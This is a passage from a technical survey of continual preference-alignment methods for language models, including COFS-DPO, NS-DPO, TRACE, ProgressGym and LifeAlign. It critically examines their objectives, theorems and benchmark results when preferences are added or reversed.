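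*OrthAlign* (2025) applies a stricter version of the same idea during training. It projects each gradient for the new preferences into a subspace orthogonal to the earlier ones, which roughly corresponds to λ = 0.

### Combining adapters from different tasks

Qi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Online DPO*, train a separate adapter for each task and then decide how much of each to use. Their single-task method is OFS-DPO ("online fast-slow chasing DPO"), and COFS-DPO extends it to several tasks.

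OFS-DPO trains two LoRA adapters on the same data. The fast one has twice the learning rate of the slow one. If $m_F$ and $m_S$ are their margins on a pair, they minimise

$$L_F = -\log \sigma(m_F) - c \log \sigma(m_F - m_S), \qquad L_S = -\log \sigma(m_S) + c \log \sigma(m_F - m_S).$$

In each formula, the left-hand term is ordinary DPO. The other term rewards the fast adapter for widening its lead over the slow one and the slow adapter for narrowing it, training both further towards the preferred answer. Every five or ten steps, the method compares their DPO losses and swaps their roles if the slow adapter has the lower loss.

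The chase term keeps updating the model after DPO's own gradient has faded. While the two adapters stay close together, the term's gradient stays at about half its maximum strength, however well they have learned the pair. With $c = 0.7$, the value for summarization, the total gradient weight on a pair with a margin of 2 is about 0.47, compared with 0.12 for DPO and 0.005 for LifeAlign. Qi and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it may be one for a stream of data that the model sees only once. With stored pairs that are replayed repeatedly, it would add to the pressure that COPR and LifeAlign were designed to remove.

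For a sequence, COFS-DPO works as follows:

1. Train a fast and a slow adapter on task 1, and keep the fast one, $\theta_1$, with a random sample of the data.
2. Start both adapters for task 2 from $\theta_1$, train them, and keep the fast one, $\theta_2$, with another sample.
3. Find the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, each between 0 and 1, for which the combined adapter $w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2$ performs best on the stored samples.

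Unlike experience replay, this method uses the stored examples only to set two numbers, the weight of each adapter in the sum, and not to train the adapters. The developer can therefore decide how much each task should count after both are finished, and could change that decision later without retraining. But a weighted sum can work only if some mixture of the two adapters is good at both tasks.

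#### The regret claim

Qi and colleagues support the method by analyzing regret, which is the average loss of the trained model minus the lowest average loss that any fixed set of parameters could reach. Their theorem gives a lower bound on regret that holds with high probability. Adding the second adapter reduces this bound by $(1 - 1/T)Gd$, where $T$ is the number of steps, $G$ limits the size of the gradient and $d$ limits how far the parameters can move. A similar theorem covers two tasks.

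These theorems give only lower bounds on regret, and a method can have a smaller lower bound without having less regret. The bound for two adapters is smaller because its proof uses a looser estimate at one step, which lowers the bound by an extra $Gd$. Regret on a single task can't be negative, so the theorem provides no information once the bound drops below zero. Qi and colleagues also derive an upper bound on regret, but they use it to motivate the pair of adapters and don't show that it is lower for their method than for DPO.

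#### Test results

On single tasks, OFS-DPO did somewhat better than DPO. GPT-4 compared each model's output with the preferred text in the dataset, using 120 test samples per evaluation. With small adapters, OFS-DPO won 57% of its comparisons on positive film reviews, while DPO won 49%. Its win rate was 3 percentage points higher than DPO's on summaries and 4 points higher on dialogue.

For the test on a sequence, Qi and colleagues used the same two groups of Reddit posts as the CPPO experiments, in the same order. They trained the small GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and a GPT-J judge model scored the summaries. The table gives averages over five runs with the smaller adapters.

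| Model | Method | Relationships, after task 1 | Relationships, at the end | Other posts, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | CPPO, heuristic weights | 5.059 | 5.410 | 4.629 |
| GPT-2 small | DPO | 5.750 | 5.773 | 4.785 |
| GPT-2 small | COFS-DPO | 5.756 | 6.398 | 5.641 |
| Llama 3 | CPPO, heuristic weights | 5.121 | 5.449 | 5.318 |
| Llama 3 | DPO | 5.809 | 5.816 | 5.473 |
| Llama 3 | COFS-DPO | 5.867 | 7.285 | 7.094 |

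COFS-DPO's final lead over DPO on the relationship posts is large enough that, under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer its summaries about 65% of the time with GPT-2 and 81% with Llama 3. Qi and colleagues attribute this lead to superior memory, but plain DPO showed no forgetting for COFS-DPO to prevent. DPO's score on the relationship posts rose slightly during task 2 with both models, as did the score of every other method in the test.

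COFS-DPO's lead also appeared only after task 2. After task 1, it scored almost the same as DPO, so the fast and slow adapters had made little difference by then. Most of the gain probably came from continuing to train on similar posts and from combining the adapters at the end.

Combining the adapters may help mainly by making the total update larger. The two weights can add up to more than 1, and if $\theta_2$ starts from $\theta_1$, the two adapters probably point in similar directions. Adding most of one to most of the other would then move the model further than either adapter alone. DPO's learning rate in this test was only 0.0000005, half that of the fast adapter, so it may have learned too little. A test of sample sizes is consistent with this explanation. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of stored samples from 100 to 500, the GPT-2 model's score rose from 5.988 to 6.398 on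 the relationship posts and from 5.156 to 5.641 on the others. If the weights had mainly improved one task by worsening the other, one score should have fallen as the other rose. Storing more than 500 samples brought no further gain.

Knowing which weights the method chose would help settle the matter, but the paper doesn't report them. It would also help to have a DPO baseline with a higher learning rate and another trained on the same stored samples. The theory behind COFS-DPO assumes that the weights add up to 1, and under that restriction the combination couldn't enlarge the update in this way.

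### Treating forgotten answers as rejected ones

*φ-DPO* (Truong, Tran and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO to models that answer questions about images. The preferred answer is the correct one from the dataset, and the rejected answer represents what a model might say if it had forgotten. A language model writes the rejected answers, which are meant to be plausible but subtly wrong, and people check them. The method uses the previous policy as its reference, adds a supervised loss on the correct answers, and multiplies DPO's loss by the same factor as LifeAlign does, here to stop common types of question from dominating training. On a sequence of five subjects, it lost an average of 0.4 points per earlier subject, compared with 1.3 for ordinary DPO on the same pairs and 15 for supervised training of an adapter.

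The "forgotten" answers come from the current task, not from a model that has forgotten an earlier one, so the pairs teach the new task more than they protect old ones. Truong and colleagues argue that a small DPO loss also keeps the policy close to its predecessor, and cite a lower limit on the KL divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t-1} \,\|\, \pi_t) \ge \frac{1}{C}\,\big(\log 2 - L_{\mathrm{DPO}}\big)^2.$$

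The DPO loss equals $\log 2$ when the policy is the same as the reference policy, and the further the loss falls below that value, the further the policy must have moved from the reference.

### What each method stores and weights

Chen and colleagues describe the general form of continual alignment as a loss on the new preferences, a term that keeps the model close to its earlier policies, and an optional memory of old preferences. The DPO methods differ in which of these parts they use and in what they weight more heavily.

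| Method | What it stores from earlier tasks | What it weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO with a moving reference | The previous policy | Nothing beyond DPO's own weighting of pairs |
| SPO | All earlier policies, or their saved probabilities if the pairs stay the same | Each new pair, by whether earlier stages favoured the same answer |
| LifeAlign | A buffer of old pairs and one adapter update per task | Each pair, by how well the policy has learned it, and the part of each update that overlaps earlier ones |
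| COFS-DPO | One adapter per task and a few hundred pairs | Each task's whole adapter, by performance on the stored pairs |
| φ-DPO | The previous policy | Each new pair, by how well the policy has learned it |

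## What happens when new preferences contradict old ones?

Most methods for continual preference learning are designed to preserve old preferences. When a new dataset reverses an earlier preference, the trained model can therefore keep giving the answer people no longer want, even if the method works as intended. A few newer methods discount or relabel old comparisons instead, but nearly all the tests of them use preference changes that researchers constructed.

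A developer may use new preferences to add preferences about something new or to replace ones that people no longer hold. Any loss of old behaviour is a fault when preferences are being added, but it is the purpose of the training when they are being replaced. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) gives everyday examples of both. An assistant may learn that its user likes energy-efficient appliances, which contradicts nothing it had on record, or that the user's favourite drink has changed.

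The literature often merges adding new preferences with replacing old ones. *CPPO* (Zhang et al.) uses attitudes that shifted during COVID-19 as motivation, but its abstract describes preferences as differing "across different domains or topics", which is what it tests. Its experiments move from one set of Reddit posts to another, and no prompt is repeated with a different preferred answer. *COPR* gives the example of a chatbot that should follow current opinion without losing historical facts. That would sometimes require replacing old opinions while usually keeping facts, but the paper's main benchmark only moves from questions to summaries to film reviews. The results for both methods are therefore about adding preferences.

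### What the objectives do with a reversed verdict

A small invented example, which isn't in the COPR papers, shows what can happen when the verdict on a prompt reverses. COPR's ideal objective is to find the policy with the smallest total KL divergence to the targets of all tasks so far:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_i}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_i^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

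Suppose a prompt has only two answers, A and B, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. In task 1, people favour A by 4 to 1, so the target probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. In task 2, people now favour B by 4 to 1. The second target starts from the policy that task 1 produced and multiplies B's odds by four, which brings both answers back to 0.5.

The policy that minimises the sum is the geometric mean of the two targets, rescaled to add up to one. Before rescaling, the mean is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.63$ for A and $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.32$ for B. The policy therefore still favours A, the outdated preference, by 2 to 1, because that preference counts in both the first task's target and the starting point for the second.

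The example assumes that the same prompt appears in both tasks, that training reaches each optimum exactly, and that both tasks have equal weight. Under the same assumptions, other training methods give very different results. The table also shows the results if more datasets arrive with the new verdict. The results for retraining on everything are for datasets of equal size and β = 1.

| Method | After the reversal | After a second dataset favouring B | After a third |
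|---|---|---|---|
| New data only, original model as reference | B by 4 to 1 | B by 4 to 1 | B by 4 to 1 |
| New data only, previous policy as reference | Even | B by 4 to 1 | B by 16 to 1 |
| Retraining on all data | Even | B by 1.5 to 1 | B by 1.9 to 1 |
| COPR's ideal objective | A by 2 to 1 | A by 1.3 to 1 | B by 1.1 to 1 |

Only the first method learns the new preference immediately, because it ignores all earlier data. Moving the reference model takes one dataset longer and then overshoots, because it keeps adding the same reward. Retraining on all the data, the usual upper bound for continual methods, averages the old and new preferences, so it never quite matches the new one. COPR needs three datasets before it ranks B higher.

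COPR's actual algorithm could be stricter. If this prompt were in the memory buffer and the policy had fitted A's 4 to 1 target exactly, the constraint would prevent the policy from moving away from that target. No constraint would apply directly to prompts outside the buffer, so whether an outdated preference persisted would depend partly on which prompts COPR had stored.

CPPO might handle the contradiction better, because it would weaken the retention penalty on A once the reward model had learned the new preference. But MAS would slow that learning.

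If the second dataset came from a different group of people, and both groups still use the model, an even split might serve them better than "B by 4 to 1". The comparisons alone don't show whether people changed their minds or different people answered.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

The most direct way to favour current preferences is to make old comparisons count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). They start from a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards can change over time:

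$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big).$$

The goal is to learn the reward at the present time, $T$. NS-DPO takes DPO's loss and multiplies each pair's term by a discount that depends on the pair's age:

$$L_{\mathrm{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma(m_i),$$

where $t_i$ is the time at which someone made the comparison, $m_i$ is the usual DPO margin and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

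In the experiments with language models, the data cover 100 time steps and $\gamma$ is usually 0.95. A pair from the latest step has a weight of 1, a pair from step 51 has a weight of 0.08 and one from the first step has 0.006. The weight halves about every 13.5 steps. If there are equally many pairs in every step, the discount shifts the balance as follows:

| First step with the new preferences | Their share of the pairs | Their share of the total weight |
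|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

If preferences change at step 81, ordinary DPO trains on four old pairs for every new one and mostly learns the old preferences. Discounting older pairs gives the new ones most of the weight. But if the change came in the last 13 steps, the old pairs would still outweigh the new ones at this discount setting.

#### The guarantee

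Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly NS-DPO can do, for a simplified class of policies in which the score of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features. They measure regret, here the gap in expected reward between the trained policy and the best policy for current preferences. With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors, regret is at most of the order of

$$d\, B_T^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4},$$

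where $n$ is the number of pairs, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $B_T$ limits the total distance that the ideal parameters move over the whole period.

If $B_T$ stays fixed, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data. Methods that assume stable preferences usually have a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so they need only four times as much. The theorem also assumes a roughly constant number of pairs per time step, so more data means a longer period. If preferences drift at a steady rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound gets larger as data accumulate. The guarantee is therefore most useful when preferences change occasionally and then settle.

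To get this bound, the developer must set $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, which requires knowing the amount of drift in advance. In practice, the choice of $\gamma$ may not need to be precise. In a synthetic test with 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps, the ideal parameters stayed fixed for a third of the period, rotated 90 degrees and then stayed fixed again. The formula would give a $\gamma$ of about 0.94, but NS-DPO kept its accuracy above 80% for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97.

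#### Tests with language models

Son and colleagues then trained LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7b-chat with three kinds of simulated drift. They measured the share of test pairs for which the margin favours the currently preferred answer, so guessing would score 50%.

The test closest to a real change of opinion uses survey answers from different countries. Preferences are sampled from American answers in the first third of the training period, from a blend of American and another country's answers in the middle third, and from only the other country's answers (Germany, Japan or Brazil) in the last third. The team kept only answers on which the two countries clearly differed. NS-DPO scored above 60% and ordinary DPO about 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, made no meaningful difference.

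The second test relabels UltraFeedback using one reward model's preferences before the change and another's after it. The change comes at step 51, 66 or 81, and reverses between 50% and 100% of the pairs. NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well when up to 70% of the pairs reversed. With more reversals and a late change, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 points. NS-DPO stayed above 50% throughout, which shows that it followed the new preferences, though it may not have learned them well.

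The third test used the HH-RLHF harmlessness prompts and shifted from a reward for helpfulness to one for safety. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO scored over 10 points higher than DPO. When it was sudden, NS-DPO again scored higher, and the gap was larger the later the change came. But for the sudden changes, Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the change, using a formula that gives 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer wouldn't normally know that date, so the tests with a fixed $\gamma$ are better evidence.

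An obvious alternative is to discard preference data from before a cut-off and run ordinary DPO on the remaining window. Son and colleagues tested this only in the synthetic setting. With a well-chosen window, it matched NS-DPO's final accuracy but trained more slowly, and it was more sensitive to the choice of window than NS-DPO was to $\gamma$. Including this baseline would have made the language-model tests more informative.

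*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) offers another way to use recency, for agents trained on scores that people give while watching them act. People's standards shift during a session, so a score of 7 at the start may not mean the same thing an hour later. The method therefore compares stretches of behaviour only within the same short window, and ignores score differences below 5% of the range. A window of ten scored stretches yields up to 45 comparisons. This removes errors caused by a changing scale, but it doesn't determine which window should count when preferences from two windows conflict.

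#### When the old preferences still hold

Discounting by age also discounts old preferences that people still hold. Suppose the first half of the period contained only summaries of relationship posts and the second half only summaries of other posts, as in a longer version of CPPO's sequence. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, the relationship posts would have 7% of the total weight, even if nobody had changed their mind about them. NS-DPO would then build in the kind of forgetting that CPPO and COPR were designed to prevent.

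Son and colleagues report that NS-DPO matches DPO when preferences don't change, but they didn't test it on data whose subjects change over time. They gave each UltraFeedback pair a random time step, so recent steps contain the same mix of subjects as old ones. Discounting old steps then only reduces statistical precision somewhat. By a standard formula for weighted samples, 100 steps discounted at 0.95 give about the same precision as 39 undiscounted ones, which may make little difference to a model when the data are plentiful.

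NS-DPO also needs the old pairs, with their dates, so it doesn't avoid retraining on old data. A developer could apply the same discount to a small replay buffer, although Son and colleagues don't test that. Discounting an old pair slows learning from it but doesn't cap it, because DPO's loss never reaches a minimum. With enough passes over the data, a large model could still memorise outdated preferences that no newer pair contradicts.

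### Relabelling the old comparisons

If a developer can state what has changed, age needn't decide anything. Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *The Realignment Problem*, start from a written policy, such as the guidelines given to human labellers, and ask what a new version of it implies for the old data. Their method, TRACE, has a stronger language model judge whether each answer in an old pair complies with the new rules. It then treats the pair in one of three ways:

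- If the preferred answer breaks the new rules and the rejected one complies, TRACE reverses the preference and trains on it with a DPO-style loss.
- If both answers break the rules, it lowers the probability of both. Optionally, a language model writes a compliant answer for the policy to prefer instead.
- If the preferred answer still complies, TRACE keeps the policy close to its old behaviour on that answer, using a KL penalty.

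The second case is needed because reversing every outdated pair would often teach the model a different bad answer. For example, the researchers' new policy bans any discussion of homeopathic remedies, while the old one banned only specific medical advice. An old pair might contain two answers that both describe such remedies, and neither should be preferred. The new policy also requires blunt criticism where the old one required politeness, but it does not change the rules on fraud and copyright. TRACE also gives more weight to pairs whose gradients point in the same direction as the gradient on a sample of pairs that follow the new rules.

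The 2026 version of *The Realignment Problem* compares TRACE with a plain DPO baseline that also had access to the judge. On PKU-SafeRLHF with 20,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B's answers complied with the new policy 70.7% of the time after TRACE and 52.2% after plain DPO. With only 5,000 pairs, TRACE still reached 55.9%. Removing the sorting step, which decides what to do with each pair, lowered compliance from 70.7% to 58.1%, so much of the gain comes from that step. Removing the KL penalty raised compliance slightly, to 71.5%, but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.2% to 64.1%.

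However, the same judge sorts the pairs and scores the results, so the policy may partly be learning that judge's errors. Human raters, who provide a separate check, preferred a model fully retrained on the new labels to TRACE in 68% of comparisons. When a request was wrapped in a fictional scenario, attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time against TRACE and 11.3% against the retrained model, which contradicts the preprint's claim that the two are almost indistinguishable in their resistance to adversarial prompts.

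TRACE can replace some preferences while protecting others, which neither COPR's task-wide multipliers nor NS-DPO's discount can do. But it works only for changes that fit a rule. Sen Sharma and colleagues keep the old preference when both answers comply with the new rule, because compliance gives no reason to reverse it. If people come to prefer short answers to long ones and both remain acceptable, TRACE will preserve the old preference. It also needs the original comparisons, which some developers don't have.

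### Nine centuries of changing values

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, look for real change in historical text. They collected 38 GB of books, legal documents and other writing from the 13th to the 21st century, and trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on each century's texts. The 18 models stand in for the people of their time. The team fine-tuned them to answer questions, using conversations chosen to be timeless and neutral about values to avoid giving them modern morals.

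A policy then moves through the nine centuries, learning at each step from preferences that the current century's model supplies. Qiu and colleagues summarise a model's values as 19 numbers, calculated from its answers to questions about moral dilemmas, principles and worldviews. They compare models by the cosine similarity of these lists. There are three challenges:

- PG-Follow scores how closely the policy matches the current century.
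- PG-Predict gives more credit for matching later centuries, so it rewards a policy for anticipating where values are going.
- PG-Coevolve lets influence run both ways. It fine-tunes the stand-in for people on the policy's answers and scores whether this moves that model toward or away from the values of later centuries.

Lifelong algorithms, the simplest methods, apply ordinary RLHF or DPO to each century's preferences, either continuing from the previous century's policy or restarting from the original model. Extrapolative algorithms instead train on a forecast of future preferences. For example, if people prefer answer A in one century and B in the next, a straight-line forecast is that people in the following century will prefer B even more strongly. The table includes the more successful of the two extrapolative versions.

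| Algorithm | PG-Follow, RLHF | PG-Follow, DPO | PG-Predict, RLHF | PG-Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, continuing | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 |
| Lifelong, restarting | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 |
| Extrapolative, continuing | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 |
| Extrapolative, restarting | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 |

DPO performed about the same whether training continued or restarted. The restarted policy carries nothing over from earlier centuries, so in this test old preferences neither hindered nor helped much. RLHF was far less stable. Qiu and colleagues mention runs that broke the model's ability to follow instructions, and both extrapolative versions with RLHF failed on PG-Coevolve for this reason. Lifelong RLHF did complete that challenge and scored 38.6, compared with 36.7 for lifelong DPO and 39.0 for extrapolative DPO.

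Qiu and colleagues report that DPO won 13 of 15 direct comparisons with RLHF, two of them because RLHF failed. They hypothesize that the reward model's starting point biases what RLHF learns, and they call all these results exploratory.

It is also hard to tell how closely the models followed the changes in preferences. PG-Follow adds up similarities over at most nine steps, so lifelong DPO's 7.03 means an average of at least 0.78 per step. A policy that never changed might also score well if the 19 numbers differ little between centuries, but the published results don't include such a policy. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their historical models reflect each century's trends only to a limited extent. This is unsurprising, since the models began as Llama 3 and had already learned from modern text. Over 99% of the documents are in English. Because PG-Follow measures only agreement with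 current preferences, it can't show whether a method keeps the old preferences worth keeping.

### Does preference training change values at all?

Training on ordinary preference data may barely change an outdated value that a developer wants to replace. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on various topics through supervised fine-tuning and then through PPO, DPO or SimPO. With UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF as the preference data, all three algorithms left the stances established by supervised fine-tuning largely unchanged. Any change was small and came early in training.

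Those datasets may contain few pairs that set one stance against another. If so, data collected for that purpose would have more effect. Son and colleagues and Sen Sharma and colleagues used data with deliberately reversed labels in their tests, and their models changed. But a developer who only keeps collecting general comparisons of helpfulness may find that the model's values don't keep up with society's.

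A model that fails to keep up could also slow the change in people. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe this with a simple mathematical model of users and their personal assistants. At each step, the assistant's picture of its user moves a fraction λ of the way toward the user's current values. The user's values move a fraction $w$ of the way toward those that suit present conditions, and a fraction α back toward the assistant's picture. (This is a new use of α, which here stands for the assistant's influence.)

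If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, and other influences such as friends are left out, these rules imply that the user eventually trails behind by a constant distance:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{w}\Big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\Big).$$

When $w$ and λ are both 0.1, the lag is ten steps' worth of change if the assistant has no influence and thirty if α is 0.2. An assistant that updates its picture faster reduces the lag, and Tomašev and colleagues conclude from their fuller model that adaptive alignment lowers the risk of values becoming locked in. The model assumes that assistants pull people toward their past values, so it can't show how strong that pull is. But it shows why lag in a widely used assistant could matter more than its benchmark scores suggest.

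### Choosing which values to keep

In the survey *Beyond Static Models*, Chen and colleagues argue that continual alignment requires arbitration (deciding which values to preserve, which to update and which to apply only in certain settings) as well as retention. They distinguish alignment forgetting, in which previously compliant behaviour gets worse, from alignment conflict, in which two current norms can't both be satisfied. They write that most existing methods deal only with forgetting.

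This is a fair reading of the field, but the distinction leaves out the simplest case in this section, where people abandon an old preference. The model then only has to stop following that preference, because there is nothing to balance against the new one. A method that treats this as a conflict will compromise between the two preferences when it should replace the old one. COPR's objective makes this compromise in the example.

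Chen and colleagues raise three questions about arbitration, the first of which is how far new data should override old. They give CPPO and COPR too much credit for addressing this question through their weights, because neither method's weights depend on whether people still hold the old preference. NS-DPO comes closer to answering it by using dates, and TRACE by using a written rule.

It is also unclear whether safety rules should outrank ordinary preferences. In Son and colleagues' third test, the preferences changed from helpfulness to safety, and the method adapted. It would have adapted just as readily to the opposite change, because a discount cannot mark some preferences as binding. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping safety constraints in frozen layers of the model and updating other preferences in small adapters. This would make the ranking explicit, but it assumes that the two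 can be separated inside a network, and it would make a mistaken safety rule harder to change.

When values differ between cultures or settings, a single average may suit nobody, and the model has to apply different preferences in different contexts. For individual users, *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* avoids part of the problem by keeping preferences in an explicit memory that the agent consults before it acts. The agent can then revise one preference without changing the others. This works because each user has the final say about their own preferences. No single user has that authority over a model shared by millions of people, so its developer has to choose who does.

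## Do the gains hold on longer sequences and in other teams' tests?

LifeAlign's gains held over a sequence of six tasks, twice as many as in the longest CPPO and COPR experiments. It performed about as well as a model trained on all the data at once. CPPO did badly in the same test, but a competing team had re-implemented it in a training pipeline that doesn't suit it. I found no tests of COPR or LifeAlign by other teams.

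### LifeAlign's six-task benchmark

Li and colleagues trained on six datasets in this order:

1. Capybara-Preferences, a collection of general instructions.
2. HC3, which has questions with answers from people and from ChatGPT.
3. The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF.
4. The helpfulness half of HH-RLHF.
5. Safe-RLHF, where a good model helps with safe requests and refuses unsafe ones.
6. TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

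The main experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. On each task, the model gets three passes of supervised fine-tuning and then three passes of preference training with DPO.

The table shows three scores, all percentages, measured after the last task and averaged over all six. ROUGE and the similar BLEU compare an answer's wording with a reference answer. The third score is a grade from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which is given the prompt, the answer, the reference and a separate rubric for each task.

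| Method | BLEU | ROUGE | Judge | Average of the three | Average BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected training | 11.5 | 15.8 | 39.7 | 22.3 | −13.4 |
| CPPO, re-implemented | 13.5 | 18.1 | 46.1 | 25.9 | −8.4 |
| EWC | 15.1 | 17.0 | 46.2 | 26.1 | −8.8 |
| Plain replay | 22.7 | 24.8 | 49.1 | 32.2 | −4.5 |
| LifeAlign | 29.1 | 26.4 | 57.4 | 37.7 | +0.9 |
| A separate model for each task | 28.7 | 27.3 | 54.8 | 36.9 | – |
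| Joint training on all six | 30.6 | 26.3 | 57.0 | 38.0 | – |

Two of the printed figures don't match the paper's scores for individual tasks. Based on those scores, unprotected training gets 44.5 from the judge, which raises its average to 23.9, and joint training gets a BLEU of 29.0, which lowers its average to 37.5. LifeAlign did about as well as joint training with either set of figures.

LifeAlign adds a focal loss and filters on parameter updates to replay. In the ablations, the average was 31.6 with neither addition, 34.5 with only the focal loss, 36.2 with only the filters, and 37.7 with both. The version with neither scored about the same as plain replay, so it probably still trained on stored examples. If so, the ablations don't show how well LifeAlign would do without old data. Li and colleagues leave a version without replay to future work.

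### The effect of the last task

Li and colleagues also report each method's average over all six stages of the sequence (the AIA defined earlier). Without the final stage, that average is 36.2 for LifeAlign and 36.3 for plain replay. Replay therefore did just as well on average until the models trained on TruthfulQA, and LifeAlign's final lead of 5.5 points depends heavily on that task.

The judge's scores for O-LoRA, which keeps each task's adapter orthogonal to the earlier ones, changed even more. Over the first five stages, O-LoRA averaged 60.2 and LifeAlign 53.2, but O-LoRA ended the sequence at 48.7, so a different method might have come first on a shorter benchmark.

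Training on TruthfulQA may do so much damage because its answers are usually a single short sentence. A model that has just learned to write such answers will write them for other tasks too, and BLEU penalises short answers. An answer a fifth as long as its reference keeps at most 2% of its score. After the last task, the unprotected model's BLEU was 0.5 on HC3 and 2.4 on Safe-RLHF, compared with about 23 for models trained only on those datasets. Some of this loss is probably a change of format rather than a loss of preferences, as with the Llama model that began to answer everything in the style of arithmetic puzzles.

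Li and colleagues also ran the sequence in reverse, with TruthfulQA first, and in one random order. LifeAlign scored highest in all three orders. Reversing the order improved BWT on the judge's score from −10.2 to −5.6 for CPPO and from −6.7 to −3.4 for replay, while LifeAlign's stayed slightly positive. LifeAlign therefore retains more than either method even when TruthfulQA isn't last, but the size of its advantage depends on the order.

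### Results with other base models

LifeAlign's lead over replay also varies with the model. These are the judge's final scores:

| Base model | CPPO | Plain replay | LifeAlign | LifeAlign's lead over replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.1 | 49.1 | 57.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.6 | 57.3 | 60.8 | 3.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 47.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 0.7 |

The paper gives no error bars, so it's hard to tell which of these leads are real. The ablation with neither addition roughly indicates the size of the noise, because it should be almost the same method as the replay baseline. The two differ by 1.5 points on BLEU and not at all on the judge's score. A lead of 0.7 could easily be noise. A developer working with Mistral would get nearly all of the benefit from replay alone.

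### Is this evidence against CPPO?

CPPO did worse than replay on all three models, but replay had 3,000 stored examples and CPPO had none. CPPO averaged about the same as EWC, which also had no old data. On every Qwen task, the judge's scores for CPPO were within about three points of those for training with no protection against forgetting, which suggests that whatever part of CPPO was running had little effect.

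Differences in the training pipeline may be the reason. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning once, before the first task, and used only reinforcement learning after that. Li and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning before every task, at 20 times the learning rate of the preference stage. CPPO's weights and retention penalty act during reinforcement learning, so they can't prevent forgetting during supervised fine-tuning, which tends to cause more of it than reinforcement learning does.

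It is also unclear what the re-implementation contained. Li and colleagues describe the preference stage as DPO for every method, but CPPO needs rewards for answers that the policy has just written, which DPO doesn't provide. They list no reward model among their settings for CPPO. They call α a "clipping parameter" and β a "reward scaling parameter", but in CPPO these are the weights on learning and retention. They also wrongly describe the original experiments as applying supervised training to one half of a dataset and PPO to the other, when CPPO used reinforcement learning on both halves. The values they used are close to the originals, and Zhang and colleagues found that changes of that size made little difference.

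The Mistral results give another reason for doubt. The final scores and BWT imply that CPPO averaged 42.9 on the judge's scale just after training on each of the first five tasks, while replay averaged 60.8. CPPO then forgot almost nothing, so its low final score on Mistral comes from a failure to learn. This is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found, and it may mean that the re-implementation didn't work properly.

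The choice of measures also puts CPPO at a disadvantage. Two of the three are based on similarity to a reference text, but CPPO trains the policy to earn reward, and its ROUGE score fell even in the original experiments. On Qwen, CPPO was only 3.1 points behind replay on the judge's score. Replay's overall lead came from the first two tasks, where it scored 14 to 15 points higher, although CPPO was ahead on harmlessness, helpfulness and TruthfulQA.

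So this test is weak evidence about CPPO as originally designed, and better evidence that CPPO can't simply be added to a modern pipeline of supervised training and DPO. The test by Qi and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because it used the original Reddit summaries and one of the original models. In it, CPPO showed no forgetting but scored below plain DPO. Neither result favours CPPO, though both teams had their own methods to promote.

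### How the tests compare

The table lists these experiments alongside those from earlier sections. The sequential DPO row refers to the study by Bhandari and colleagues, which measured forgetting but did not test a remedy.

| Test | Tasks | Model trained | Old data kept | Judge | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO, Reddit summaries | 2 | GPT-2 small (0.12 billion parameters) | None | GPT-J, trained on the preferences from both tasks | Not stated |
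| CPPO, Reddit forums | 3 | Llama-7B, top eight layers | None | SteamSHP | 3 |
| COPR, different tasks | 3 | Llama-7B | 5% | SteamSHP, a GPT-J reward model and DistilBERT | Not stated |
| COFS-DPO, Reddit summaries | 2 | GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B | About 500 examples | GPT-J | 5 |
| Sequential DPO, pairs of objectives | 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, adapter only | None | None (scores fixed answers) | 1 |
| LifeAlign | 6 | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | A buffer that takes in 20% of each new dataset | DeepSeek-V3 | Not stated |

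The rows differ in almost every respect, so the scores can't be used to rank methods across studies. The LifeAlign benchmark is the only one here with more than three tasks, but it leaves out COPR, which had beaten both CPPO and DPO with replay on other tasks.

### Judges that share the training data

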